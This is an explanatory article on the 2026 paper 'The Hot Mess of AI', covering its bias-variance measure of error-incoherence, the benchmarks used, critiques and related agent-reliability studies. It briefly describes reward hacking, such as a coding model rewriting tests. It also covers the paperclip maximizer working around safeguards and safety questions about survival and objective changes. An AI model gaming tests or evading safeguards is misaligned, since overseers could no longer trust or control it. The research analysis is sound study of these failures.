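# The "Hot Mess of AI" paper: do AI systems fail inconsistently or by pursuing wrong goals?

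## What did the researchers claim, and what led up to it?

*The Hot Mess of AI* is a 2026 research paper about how AI systems fail. Its five authors, two of them employees of the AI company Anthropic, asked whether AI models fail by consistently doing the wrong thing or by behaving in ways that serve no consistent goal. They measured how much each kind of failure contributed to the errors of models from the first half of 2025, and used the results to make a prediction about more capable AI.

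People who worry about advanced AI have long told the story of the paperclip maximizer. The owner of a paperclip company orders a very powerful AI to make as many paperclips as possible. The order has no limit, so the AI overthrows human governments and covers the Earth with paperclip factories. The AI pursues a single wrong goal extremely well, without any malfunction.

In a blog post with the same title as the paper, *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) offer a different story. ("Hot mess" is American slang for a person in obvious disorder.) An AI sets out to run a nuclear power plant, gets distracted reading French poetry, and the reactor melts down. No goal explains the meltdown. On another day the same AI might have run the plant well or caused some unrelated accident.

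Which story is closer to the truth matters in practice. A paperclip maximizer would work around safeguards because they stand between it and its goal. The power plant AI would not keep up an effort to get around them for long, so alarms, second checks and the other methods that already protect people from tired or careless operators would have some chance against it.

### The terms

A language model is a program that continues text one token at a time, where a token is a word or piece of a word. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one partly at random, adds it to the text and repeats. Because of the random picks, the same model can answer the same question differently each time it tries, and each attempt is called a sample.

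A reasoning model is a language model that writes out its working before it answers, sometimes over thousands of tokens. The number of tokens in that working is its reasoning length. Some of these models can also act, for instance by running commands on a computer and reading the output, and these are called agents. Researchers compare models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a known scoring method, such as multiple-choice science questions with an answer key, or faults in real software with tests that show whether a repair works.

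Misalignment is a mismatch between what an AI system does or aims at and what its developers intend. One cause is goal misspecification, where developers train a model towards an objective that differs from what they want. For example, a company that wants its assistant to give sound medical information, but trains it on how satisfied users report being, may end up with an assistant that reassures sick people. In reward hacking, a closely related problem, a model gets a high score by means that defeat the purpose of the score, as when a coding model that earns points for passing tests learns to rewrite the tests. In both cases, training has taught the model the wrong behavior, so it will tend to fail the same way every time.

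Alignment researchers have worried more about a third possibility, that a model trained on a good objective ends up competently pursuing some other goal that nobody trained it for. This is easy to confuse with pursuing a wrong goal that came from the training objective, and many of the paper's conclusions depend on the difference.

The researchers gave the same model the same task many times and split its error into bias, the consistent part, and variance, the inconsistent part. If the right answer to a question is C, a model that answers B every time has an error that is all bias, while a model whose answers scatter over A, B, C and D has an error that comes largely from variance. The paper's measure, error-incoherence, is the share of the total error that comes from variance, and it runs from 0 to 1. It doesn't measure how many errors a model makes, so a model that rarely fails can still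 score close to 1.

### From an essay to a conference poster

The idea goes back to a March 2023 essay by Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, a machine learning researcher. He analyzed a familiar argument for catastrophic risk, which is that AI will match and then far exceed the intelligence of the smartest humans, that a machine that intelligent will be extremely effective at reaching whatever goal it has, and that the result will be disaster if the goal departs even slightly from human values. Sohl-Dickstein saw an unstated assumption in this argument, that a superintelligent machine would also be "supercoherent", or far more consistent in pursuing a goal than any person or human institution has ever been.

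He gave several reasons to doubt it. Humans seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet they change their goals and sabotage their own plans all the time. When the language models of 2023 misbehaved, they hardly ever seemed to be pursuing a rival goal, and small changes in the wording of a request, or in the random numbers used to choose their words, could change what they did. Complex systems are generally harder to control than simple ones, and acting only in pursuit of one well-defined goal is a very tight constraint. So he proposed the opposite hypothesis, that the more intelligent an agent is, the less coherent its behavior tends to be, and supported it with a small survey of fellow scientists. He acknowledged that the hypothesis might fail, for example if a sufficiently intelligent system used its intelligence to make itself more coherent.

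Alexander Hägele, of the Swiss university EPFL, and Aryo Pradipta Gema, of the University of Edinburgh, tested the idea on actual models in the summer of 2025 as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. Anthropic had announced the program as a pilot that would pay 10 to 15 people to do full-time AI safety research for six months under the guidance of its own researchers, with the first group starting in March 2025. By Anthropic's count, the program has now had more than 200 fellows. Fellows are not Anthropic employees, so the common description of the work as "Anthropic's paper" is a little loose. Their co-authors were Henry Sleight of the organization Constellation and, from Anthropic, Ethan Perez and Sohl-Dickstein. Sohl-Dickstein was therefore helping to test his own hypothesis, which is normal in science but relevant where the results are open to interpretation.

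The researchers submitted the paper to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), one of the main machine learning conferences. ICLR's submission deadline was 24 September 2025, and its decisions were due on 22 January 2026. The researchers posted the paper online on 30 January, and the blog post followed in February on Anthropic's alignment research site.

Within days, a post titled *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* appeared on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place. It criticized the paper, and the blog post even more, for drawing conclusions about future AI that the experiments did not support. The researchers replied in the comments and later revised their wording, changing "incoherence" to "error-incoherence".

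In April the researchers presented the work at ICLR in Rio de Janeiro as a poster, a printed summary that authors stand beside and discuss with whoever stops. According to Paper Copilot's *ICLR 2026 statistics*, the conference accepted 5,340 of about 19,800 submissions, or roughly 27 percent. All but 223 of the accepted papers were posters, so the format is no sign of low regard. The conference's page for the paper has the abstract but no reviews, and acceptance alone doesn't show what the reviewers thought of the step from the measurements to the prediction.

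On 26 May, the online magazine Tech Policy Press published Jennifer Kinne's commentary on the paper, *The Blind Spot in AI Safety*. Kinne (2026), who has worked in research operations, risk and compliance at Harvard for more than 20 years, accepted the measurements but argued that they don't detect a model whose answers stay consistent while drifting away from the facts.

### The claims and how strong they are

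The researchers' firmest claim is that variance accounts for a larger share of a model's error when the model has reasoned for longer or taken more actions. They found this on every task and with every leading model they measured. The tasks included multiple-choice questions, software repair and questions about the model's own attitude to matters such as being switched off. The pattern also held for small models that the team trained to imitate a simple mathematical procedure. In the replies to *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, one of the researchers called the relationship "extremely robust". The critique's author did not dispute it, and wrote that the paper could honestly have reported a result about task length.

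Hägele and colleagues also found that error-incoherence rose sharply when a model spontaneously wrote more on one attempt at a question than it typically writes on that question. Raising the reasoning budget, a setting that allows or asks the model to think for longer, had a much smaller effect and made errors slightly more consistent in most of the models. The link between longer reasoning and incoherence is therefore not a reason to limit how long models think.

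The researchers also tried ensembling, which means combining several attempts into one answer. This lowered the variance, as statistical theory predicts. They questioned how much it could help an agent acting in the world, because an agent can't average several attempts at an irreversible action.

*The Hot Mess of AI* claims much less about model size than its reputation suggests. Larger models make fewer errors overall, but whether those errors are more consistent depends on the experiment. On easy questions, larger models made more consistent errors than smaller ones. On the hardest questions, this difference disappeared or reversed, and in the mathematical imitation task, larger models made less consistent errors. The researchers and their February critic disagreed about the overall trend across the experiments. The abstract concludes only that scale alone "seems unlikely to eliminate"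 the inconsistency. This is much weaker than Sohl-Dickstein's 2023 hypothesis that intelligence makes agents less coherent. The experiments clearly supported a different claim, about long tasks.

The researchers inferred their prediction about future AI from these results. Their argument is roughly that errors become less consistent as tasks get longer, that making models bigger does not reliably reverse this, and that people will give more capable models longer and harder tasks. They conclude that when those models fail, their failures will more often be inconsistent, closer to industrial accidents than to the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The first two claims rest on the team's measurements, and the third is a safe guess about how people will use AI. But the conclusion also requires the measured patterns to continue in systems far more capable than any the team tested. The researchers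 did not investigate what causes the patterns, which would have given a better idea of when they might stop.

The paper's abstract describes future AIs as "less likely to exhibit consistent pursuit of a misaligned goal", which is a comparison and doesn't give the absolute risk. Before its February revision, the blog post called the results "evidence" about how future AI may fail; it now calls them "a piece of evidence". In the LessWrong discussion, a team member agreed that some of the writing had overstated what the work implied for alignment, especially for superintelligence.

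The researchers' one practical conclusion was that work on reward hacking and goal misspecification becomes relatively more important, even though both are consistent failures and the paper predicts inconsistent ones. If capable models seldom settle by themselves on a goal that nobody trained them for, then the remaining wrong goals are mostly ones that developers train in by mistake. A very capable model would pursue such a goal competently, so the paper allows for something like the paperclip maximizer if developers trained a model to make paperclips. The researchers wrote that with a badly chosen training objective they would expect this kind of error to dominate as models improve, but they believed that their own tasks contained no meaningful amount of it.

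The short version that has since circulated, that AI fails incoherently, leaves out most of this. Kinne writes that frontier AI systems "will fail unpredictably rather than through coherent misalignment", though she goes on to quote the abstract's more careful sentence. Her wording turns a shift in the make-up of errors into a statement about all failures, and it drops the exception for badly chosen training goals. The team is partly to blame, because the summary at the top of its blog post still describes failures as "increasingly dominated by incoherence rather than systematic misalignment", and a hurried reader will remember the second half of that phrase. Incoherence can also make up a growing share of errors for a long time without accounting for more than half of them.

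In the blog post, "frontier" refers to the frontier of summer 2025, and the models it covers are Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, o3-mini and o4-mini from OpenAI, and Qwen3 from the Chinese company Alibaba. All four came out in the first five months of that year, so the claim about how "frontier AI" fails rests on models that were already about a year old when the conference met in Rio.

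## How does the paper measure incoherence?

The measurement rests on an old identity in statistics. Suppose the right answer to a sum is 10, and a student answers 12 on one attempt and 14 on the next. The squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. The student's average answer is 13. It misses the right answer by 3, and 3 squared is 9. Each attempt also lies 1 away from the average answer, and 1 squared is 1. So the average error of 10 has two parts, 9 from being wrong on average and 1 from wavering. In general,

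error = bias² + variance

The gap between the right answer and an attempt can be split into two steps, one from the right answer to the average answer and one from there to the attempt. The squared gap equals the sum of the two squared steps plus twice their product. The first step is the same for every attempt, and the second averages to zero because attempts above the average cancel those below it. The products therefore also average to zero, leaving only the two squares, which is why the parts always add up.

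Textbooks apply this identity to training. A researcher trains the same kind of model several times on different data, and each trained copy supplies one attempt. For example, in *Rethinking Bias-Variance Trade-off for Generalization of Neural Networks*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2020) randomly split 50,000 images into two halves and trained one copy of an image classifier on each half. They did this three times, which gave them six copies of each model. Variance then measures how much the result of training depends on the training data.

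Hägele and colleagues instead gave the same trained model each task at least 30 times. For the multiple-choice questions, they put ten different sets of example questions before the real one and ran the model three times with each set. The variance on these questions therefore comes partly from changes in the prompt and partly from the model's random choice of words. For the safety questions and software repairs, they simply repeated the task.

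This changes what counts as bias. Suppose one copy of a model picks up a false belief by chance in training, and other copies would not share it. The belief adds to the variance in the textbook setting, because the copies disagree, but it adds to the bias in the *Hot Mess* setting, because this one copy makes the same mistake every time. Low variance in the paper means that a model repeats itself, and doesn't show whether a retrained model would make the same mistakes.

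### Thirty attempts at one question

The identity can be applied to a question with four options by writing each answer as a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for the others. If A is correct, the target is (1, 0, 0, 0). The Brier score is the sum of the squared differences between the answer and the target. A right answer scores 0, and a wrong one scores 2 because it is off by 1 in two places.

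The average answer is the share of attempts that went to each option. If 27 attempts choose A, the correct option, and 3 choose B, the average is (0.9, 0.1, 0, 0). This differs from the correct answer, (1, 0, 0, 0), by 0.1 in two places, so the squared bias is 0.02. Each of the 3 wrong attempts has a squared error of 2, so the average error over all 30 attempts is 0.2. The remaining 0.18 is variance.

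| 30 attempts, A correct | Error | Bias² | Variance | Variance ÷ error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 B | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 15 A, 15 B | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 27 A, 3 B | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.9 |
| 15 B, 15 C | 2 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The model in the last row alternates between B and C, yet three quarters of its error counts as bias because its average answer stays far from A. Even a model that scatters its answers evenly over B, C and D has an incoherence of only one third, and one that guesses evenly among all four options gets 0.5. With single-letter answers and the Brier score, a value near 1 means that the model is nearly always right and occasionally slips, although Hägele and colleagues describe a value of 1 in their blog post as meaning that errors are random.

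### The link to the success rate

In the first three rows of the table, the ratio in the last column equals the share of attempts that were correct. This holds whenever all the wrong answers fall on one option. If the model answers correctly in a share s of its attempts, the error is 2(1 − s) and the variance is 2s(1 − s), so dividing the variance by the error gives s. Spreading the wrong answers over several options raises the ratio, but with four options it never exceeds (1 + 2s)/3. For a single question, the ratio therefore largely reflects the success rate.

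It becomes more informative over a set of tasks. Hägele and colleagues define error-incoherence as

error-incoherence = sum of the variances ÷ sum of the errors

where both sums run over all the questions in the set. A question that the model always gets right adds nothing to either sum.

Suppose two models each fail in 10 percent of their attempts at 100 tasks, where each task has only one way to fail. The first always fails at the same ten tasks and never at the other ninety, so its error-incoherence is 0. The second fails one time in ten at every task, so its error-incoherence is 0.9. The ratio is higher for the second model because its failures are spread over all the tasks instead of concentrated on a few. For tasks like these, the ratio equals the chance that a model would succeed if it retried the task behind a randomly chosen failure.

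On tasks of this kind, the ratio therefore can't exceed the model's overall success rate, and it reaches that rate only if the failures are spread perfectly evenly. A model that succeeds in 40 percent of its attempts can score at most 0.4, however erratic its answers seem.

Adding up the variances and errors before dividing also gives a lot of weight to questions that a model consistently misses. For example, the questions in the first and third rows of the table have ratios of 0 and 0.9, which average 0.45. But their variances add up to 0.18 and their errors to 2.2, so the error-incoherence of the two together is only about 0.08. A set with one question like the first row needs thirteen like the third to bring its ratio above one half.

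The measure doesn't depend on the content of a model's reasoning or on whether its mistakes serve a purpose. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* pointed out that a broken model giving the same answer to every question would count as perfectly coherent. In reply, one of the researchers suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" as a more precise name for what they measured.

### When models state probabilities

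The paper's main multiple-choice results use a different error from the Brier score. Hägele and colleagues asked Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini to state the probability that each option was correct, with the four numbers adding up to 1. This gives an unsure model a way to express its doubt, where a single letter would force it to gamble. The researchers then scored the answers by cross-entropy, which depends only on the probability p that the model gave to the correct option:

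error = −ln p

A model that assigns the correct option a probability of 0.9 has an error of 0.11. The error rises to 0.69 at a probability of 0.5 and to 4.6 at 0.01, so it is much larger when the model is confidently wrong.

The paper's formula omits the minus sign, as does the one in Yang and colleagues, which Hägele and colleagues cite as their source. Without it, the error would be negative and couldn't equal the sum of two positive parts. *It's an Alignment, Not a Trade-off* (2023) gets the sign right by writing the error as a divergence from the correct answer. The omission doesn't affect the bias and variance terms, which the paper states correctly.

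Those terms use the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another. It is 0 when the two are identical. Writing D for it,

error = D(correct answer, average answer) + average of D(average answer, each attempt)

The first term corresponds to the squared bias, although nothing in it is squared, and the second is the variance. The two add up exactly only if the attempts are averaged in an unusual way. This average takes the geometric mean of each option's probabilities across all attempts (for two attempts, the square root of their product), then rescales the four results so that they add up to 1.

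Suppose a model gives the correct answer, A, a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1 on one attempt, then the reverse on the next. The geometric mean for each option is the square root of 0.09, or 0.3. These add up to 0.6, so rescaling them to total 1 makes each 0.5. The bias is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. The variance is minus the logarithm of the total before rescaling, −ln 0.6, or 0.51. Their sum, 1.20, equals the average of the errors on the two attempts, 0.11 and 2.30. The ratio of variance to total error is 0.42.

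If the same model had given A and B a probability of 0.5 each on both attempts, its error would have been 0.69, all of it bias. Being equally unsure on every attempt therefore counts as consistent error, and the ratio is less closely related to the success rate than it is when answers are single letters.

If a model gives an option a probability of zero on even one attempt, the geometric mean for that option is zero and its logarithm is infinite. Hägele and colleagues avoided this by adding 10⁻¹² (one part in a trillion) to every probability and rescaling. The addition makes practically no difference for hedged answers, but it matters a great deal for single letters. A wrong letter amounts to giving the correct option a probability of 10⁻¹², which carries a penalty of 27.6 points.

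With this smoothing, the four rows of the table have KL ratios of 0, 0.95, 1.00 and 0.47. The ratio is close to 1 whenever the correct letter is clearly the most common one. It also depends on the size of the added number: with 0.001 in place of 10⁻¹², the ratio for the even split between A and B would be 0.79 instead of 0.95.

The paper describes the probability format only for the three commercial models. Much of its analysis of model size uses the open Qwen3 models, which presumably answered with single letters and were therefore scored with this steeper version of the measure. However, the researchers repeated their analyses with the Brier score, which needs no smoothing, and found the same general patterns.

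### Why plain right and wrong won't do

A simpler measure would count each wrong answer as 1 and each right answer as 0. This 0/1 error can also be split into bias and variance. The bias is 1 if the model's most common answer is wrong and 0 if it is right, and the variance is the share of attempts that differ from the most common answer.

Bias and variance don't always add up to the error, because departing from the most common answer can help or hurt. If A is correct, a model that answers A 27 times and B 3 times has a bias of 0 and a variance of 0.1, and its error is their sum, 0.1. If it instead answers B 27 times and A 3 times, the bias is 1 and the variance is still 0.1, but the error is 0.9. The variance has to be subtracted because the three departures were right answers. With four options, departures from a wrong answer may land on other wrong answers, and then the variance doesn't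 affect the error.

Over the two questions together, the average bias is 0.5, the average variance is 0.1 and the average error is 0.5. Bias and variance don't add up to the error, so "the share of the error that comes from variance" has no meaning. Hägele and colleagues therefore report the 0/1 bias and variance separately and compute no ratio from them. *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks* (2018) said that cross-entropy doesn't split cleanly into bias and variance either. That is true with ordinary averages, but using the geometric mean makes a clean split possible.

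### How many attempts are enough?

Thirty attempts give only an estimate of how a model would behave over a very large number. To check this estimate, Hägele and colleagues collected 100 answers per question from o3-mini, drew smaller batches from them at random, and compared the results across batch sizes. The averages over all questions stabilized at around 30 attempts.

The researchers caution that this doesn't hold for individual questions. A model that fails a question once in a hundred attempts will get through 30 attempts without failing about three times out of four, making the question look safe. The figures are better suited to comparing large groups of questions than to finding rare failures.

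The simple formula also slightly understates the variance, because attempts lie closer to their own average than to the model's true long-run average. Yang and colleagues corrected for this under squared error by dividing by one less than the number of attempts, but found no such correction for the KL version. Hägele and colleagues write that they know of no unbiased estimator for either of the scores they used. With 30 independent attempts, the correction for the Brier score would raise the variance by about 3 percent, too little to affect any of the paper's main comparisons.

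### Software, safety questions and a toy problem

For software repair, the researchers used SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 faults from real open-source projects. Each fault comes with unit tests, small programs that each check one piece of behavior. Some tests fail before the repair and should pass after it, while others already pass and should keep passing.

Each test works like a question with two possible outcomes. If the model's code passes it in a share s of the runs, then

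error = 1 − s, bias² = (1 − s)², variance = s(1 − s)

and the ratio is again s, the success rate. The researchers averaged these quantities over the tests belonging to a task. If a task has two tests, and the code passes one of them in all 30 runs and the other in 18, the error is 0.2, the squared bias 0.08 and the variance 0.12. The ratio is 0.6, which is the success rate on the second test.

With this averaging, a task counts more when the code fails a larger share of its tests. A repair that depends on one test out of a hundred hardly counts in the total, even if the model fails at it every time and the program stays broken. The method also can't distinguish failures that produce the same test results. The team stopped any run that took more than an hour or 250 messages and scored it as if the code had not changed. Two runs that went wrong in different ways and then ran out of time therefore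 count as the same failure.

The safety questions came from Model-Written Evals, a collection that covers topics such as whether a model wants to survive and whether it would accept a change in its objectives. In the multiple-choice form, the "correct" answer is the one labeled as aligned with what developers want. A model that consistently picks the other answer has high bias.

Hägele and colleagues also removed the options and let the models answer in their own words. They fed each answer, without the reasoning before it, into an OpenAI program that turns text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. The variance is the average squared distance of a question's 30 embeddings from their mean. An open question has no target embedding, so bias and total error can't be calculated. The results therefore show whether answers vary more,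 but not whether variance makes up a larger share of the error. The variance may also include differences in wording between answers that agree in substance.

The team trained its own small models to find the lowest point of a curved mathematical surface through a long series of steps. For these models, bias is how far the average end point lies from the lowest point, and variance is how widely the end points scatter. Both measures account for the steepness of the surface. The models always chose the most probable next token, so repeating a run from the same starting point would have given the same result. The researchers therefore measured variance across 4,096 different starting points. This is a reasonable measure of unreliability, but it differs from the variance between repeated attempts at an identical task.

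In all of these cases except the open-ended answers, someone had to specify the right result in advance. The researchers therefore chose tasks with answer keys, tests or a known lowest point, and avoided using another language model as a judge. They acknowledge that this choice limits what they can measure about open-ended goals or hidden objectives. A request such as "advise this patient" has many good answers, and a model can vary among them without making an error.

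Even with a clear target, the bias combines two different problems. Hägele and colleagues write it as a sum:

bias = departure of the model from its training objective + departure of that objective from what the developers intended

The experiments measure only the total, so the figures don't show whether the second part was negligible. The researchers believe it was, but that is a judgment about their tasks.

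### What if the answer key is wrong?

The textbook identity has a third term, for noise in the data that no model could predict. Hägele and colleagues set it to zero "for simplicity", which assumes that every answer key is correct.

Suppose the answer key lists A but the correct answer is B. A model that knows the subject and answers B all 30 times gets an error of 2 and an error-incoherence of 0, the same as a model with a fixed false belief. A few such questions can change the overall result substantially. For example, if a model answers 98 correctly keyed questions as in the third row of the table, getting each right 27 times out of 30, its error-incoherence is 0.9. Adding two wrongly keyed questions that the model always answers truthfully lowers it to 0.75.

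Other flaws can have the opposite effect. If two options are both correct but the answer key accepts only one, a model may alternate between them, and half of its answers will count as errors, with a good deal of variance. An unclear question could have either effect.

Such flaws are well documented in MMLU, the general-knowledge benchmark that the paper used alongside the science benchmark GPQA. For *Are We Done with MMLU?* (2024), Gema, Leang and colleagues had 14 experts check 100 questions from each of MMLU's 57 subjects. They estimated that 6.49 percent of all MMLU questions contain errors. The answer key is wrong in 1.42 percent of questions, no option is correct in 0.62 percent, and several are correct in 1.54 percent. The other flawed questions have unclear wording or options. The errors are heavily concentrated in certain subjects. The experts found a wrong answer key for 33 of the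 100 virology questions and 21 of the 100 college chemistry questions.

The *Hot Mess* team also drew 100 questions from each subject, which gives small, error-ridden subjects like virology as much weight as large ones. With each subject weighted equally, about 1.9 percent of the answer keys were wrong in the sample that Gema and colleagues checked.

GPQA has 448 four-option questions in biology, physics and chemistry. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), its "Diamond" subset consists of 198 questions that both expert checkers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Hägele and colleagues evidently used the full set, since they count 17,920 answers for each model and setting, which is 40 for each of the 448 questions.

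The keys are also hard to check. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, searched seven benchmarks, including Diamond, for questions on which stronger models choose the keyed answer less often than weaker ones, a typical sign of a wrong key. To measure how well this worked, they had AI models judge which keys were wrong, but for Diamond they treated every key as correct because judging those takes expert knowledge.

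Few answer keys in GPQA Diamond can be wrong, unless models have memorized wrong keys from their training data. As of 1 September 2026, the best model on Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* leaderboard agreed with 95.45 percent of the keys. It disagreed on about nine questions, and some of those disagreements will be its own mistakes. The other 250 questions in GPQA did not meet the Diamond standard, so wrong keys are probably more common among them.

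Wrong answer keys matter most on easy questions, where models make few real mistakes. As models improve, their real errors on these questions become rarer, while their apparent errors on wrongly keyed questions remain and become more consistent. The measured error-incoherence then falls for a reason unrelated to how the models fail. This could explain part of the paper's finding that larger models make more consistent errors on easy questions, and part of the low error-incoherence on questions that need little reasoning. The paper doesn't repeat the analysis without the suspect questions. Doing so for MMLU would be fairly easy, since Aryo Pradipta Gema is an author of both papers and the checked questions are public.

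## Do failures become less consistent when models reason or act for longer?

Hägele and colleagues call the link between longer reasoning or action and less consistent errors "our most robust finding". But this is a correlation, and longer tasks also tend to be harder.

### Sorting tasks by length

For the multiple-choice benchmarks, Hägele and colleagues averaged the number of tokens a model wrote across its attempts at each question. They sorted the questions by this average, split them into equal-sized groups, and calculated error-incoherence for each group. For software repair, they counted actions instead of tokens. Each of the three commercial models attempted all 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks 30 times in a bare command-line environment.

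On GPQA, error-incoherence rose with reasoning length for every model, though more steeply for some. Qwen3 models of different sizes showed almost the same relationship, even though the larger ones answered more questions correctly. On MMLU, too, reasoning length predicted Qwen3's error-incoherence much better than model size did.

The curves show only variance's share of the error, so they can hide changes in the amount of error. On GPQA, both bias (consistent error) and variance grew with reasoning length, but variance grew faster.

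On software repair, o4-mini's error-incoherence was already high for tasks that took few actions and rose only moderately as the number of actions increased. o3-mini's started lowest and rose most steeply. o3-mini was also the only model whose success rate rose with the number of actions. It did badly overall, and a task that a model fails every time counts as pure bias, so part of the steep rise may come from longer tasks that it solved at least sometimes.

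The trend was less uniform on the safety questions. The paper's main text covers the set about a model's survival instinct, where error-incoherence rose with reasoning length. For the other multiple-choice sets, the researchers show only those with a noticeable trend, so the abstract's "across all tasks" slightly overstates the results. When they removed the answer options, the models' answers varied more on questions that took longer reasoning, with a few exceptions.

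On one safety question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 switched between options A and B on almost every attempt. A safety test that used this question only once would have recorded the aligned answer or the other one more or less by luck. The researchers picked this example because its variance was among the highest in the data, so it is an extreme case.

Error-incoherence also rose as the number of steps grew in the small models that the team trained to find the lowest point of a surface. The task stayed the same throughout, so harder questions can't explain the rise. But small models that do one kind of calculation are weak evidence about what happens when a large model reasons in words.

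### Are long questions just harder?

Accuracy on the multiple-choice benchmarks fell as reasoning got longer. Hägele and colleagues acknowledge that sorting by length also sorts by difficulty, and that less consistent mistakes on more complex tasks are perhaps unsurprising. A student who finds a subject too hard will guess, so their mistakes will vary more than those of a student who knows the subject but repeats the same mistake because of one false belief.

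Reasoning length seems to depend partly on the question, because different models wrote at length on the same ones. It matches human judgments of difficulty less well. On GPQA, which has human difficulty labels, the average reasoning length was about the same in the three hardest categories.

Lower accuracy doesn't raise error-incoherence by itself, since error-incoherence on a single question tends to fall along with the success rate. It rises across a group of questions only if the failures spread more evenly over the questions or the wrong answers scatter over more of the options.

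To separate length from difficulty, the researchers compared attempts at the same question. They split the attempts at each GPQA question at the median reasoning length, so that the shorter and longer groups contained the same questions. They split the attempts at each software task in the same way, by number of actions. The longer attempts were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their error-incoherence was substantially higher. This was true of the commercial models and Qwen3 on GPQA, and of software repair.

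Long attempts can be as accurate as short ones and still have higher error-incoherence. For example, a model might answer two questions, each with one tempting wrong option. In its short attempts, it always gets the first question right and the second wrong. In its long attempts, it gets each question right half the time. Accuracy is 50 percent in both groups, but error-incoherence is 0 for the short attempts and 0.5 for the long ones. It is harder to predict which questions the long attempts will get wrong.

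The median split rules out the simplest objection, that answers vary only because a question is hard. If that were so, the longer and shorter attempts at the same question would vary equally. Wrong answer keys can't explain the difference either, because both groups contain the same wrongly keyed questions.

The median split holds the question fixed, but it doesn't rule out that longer reasoning makes more of the answers defensible, whatever the model. For example, a rule of thumb may lead every quick attempt at a chemistry question to B. A full derivation has more places to choose an approximation or drop a factor, and could plausibly end at A, C or D. That spread would be a property of the question, and people working on it would show the same pattern.

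Someone who only wants to predict what a model's errors on long tasks will look like can use the correlation regardless of its cause. But if any solver would show the same pattern, the experiment is much weaker evidence that language models in particular tend to become incoherent as they work for longer.

Cause and effect may also run the other way. An attempt may get long because it has already gone wrong and the model, which hasn't settled on an answer, is rechecking its work and starting again. That would explain why raising the reasoning budget had so little effect.

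Two smaller issues also remain. On GPQA, the example questions in the prompt changed between attempts, which may have made some attempts longer. On the software tasks, some long runs counted as failures because they hit the time or message limit, no matter how close they were to a working repair. This could raise or lower the figure for long runs.

### Do other agents repeat their mistakes?

Several research groups have run agents many times on the same tasks, usually to check how reliable a single-run benchmark score is. Most did not calculate error-incoherence or compare long tasks with short ones, but their counts of successes and failures show whether failures are spread across all the tasks or recur on the same ones.

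The largest of these studies, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), also used SWE-bench Verified. It ran each of twelve setups ten times on all 500 tasks, for a total of 60,000 attempts. In one setup, the model Devstral-2 solved 63.5 percent of the tasks in an average run. Over five attempts, it solved 76.2 percent of the tasks at least once and 49.1 percent every time. Its results were therefore mixed on about 27 percent of the tasks. It failed every time on about 24 percent, and these tasks account for roughly two thirds of its failed attempts.

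In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) ran four models five times on each of 50 tasks from the same benchmark. The table combines his figures with those for DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2, two of the setups that Bjarnason and colleagues tested.

| Model | Attempts that succeeded | Failures from tasks failed 5 times out of 5 | Same share if all tasks were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 18% | at least 80% | 45% |
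| DeepSWE-preview | 34% | 72% | 19% |
| GPT-5 | 44% | 68% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50% | at least 36% | 6% |
| Devstral-2 | 64% | 65% | 2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% | at least 40% | 1% |

The last column is (1 − s)⁴, where s is the agent's success rate. This is the probability that, after one failure, the other four attempts at the same task would all fail if the agent had the same chance of success on every task. Three entries in the third column are minimums because Mehta counted only tasks for which the agent submitted a repair on every run. His figure for Gemini is 16 percent, but adding the five tasks for which it never submitted anything raises this to 36 percent.

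All six models repeatedly failed the same tasks, far more often than if their failures had been spread evenly across tasks, which means their errors contained a lot of bias. Claude solved 27 of the 50 tasks every time and submitted a wrong repair every time on another seven, leaving 52 failures among the remaining 16 tasks. Even if those 52 failures were spread as evenly as possible, and each repair counted only as right or wrong, Claude's error-incoherence would be at most 0.20. Correcting for the small number of runs raises the limit to 0.25.

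These figures don't contradict the length result, which is about how the share changes between short and long tasks, but they count against the blog post's stronger claim that errors on long tasks are "variance dominated". The comparison is rough because Hägele and colleagues scored each unit test separately. Their scoring therefore includes the variance added when a repair breaks different tests on different runs, which Mehta's scoring leaves out.

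### Same failure, same mistake?

Mehta found several cases where an agent failed a task five times by making the same mistake each time. Fixing one bug in Astropy, an astronomy library, required removing an automatic data conversion. In all five runs, Claude kept the conversion and tried to add a warning about it instead. GPT-5 misread the bug report in the same way and also failed every time.

Mehta describes such repeated wrong repairs as nearly identical, but his measurements don't fully support that. Their text overlapped by an average of 0.18 to 0.39, depending on the model, compared with 0.01 for repairs of unrelated tasks. Unrelated tasks are a weak baseline, though, because two repairs of the same bug will usually change the same part of the program. Scores for similarity in meaning were higher, at 0.80 to 0.91, but even unrelated repairs scored around 0.5 on that measure.

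His results on length lean in the same direction as those of Hägele and colleagues. Shorter runs were somewhat more likely to end in a wrong repair that the agent submitted every time, with a correlation of −0.26. But some long runs also failed consistently. On one bug in a plotting library, Gemini reached the limit of 250 steps in all five runs, cycling through the same commands without ever editing the code.

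In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), Mehta gave four agents 200 questions that required combining facts from several documents, with ten runs per question. Questions that took more steps produced a greater variety of action sequences (correlation 0.51). Some of this is automatic, because a longer sequence has more places where two runs can differ. Different sequences can also still lead to the same answer.

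In that study, 61 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.5's errors were on questions where it used at most two different sequences in ten runs, compared with 25 percent for Llama 3.1 70B. Some of the apparent consistency came from the scoring. About 30 percent of the consistent failures on the hardest questions were right answers written differently from the key, such as "Pasek and Paul" instead of "Pasek & Paul".

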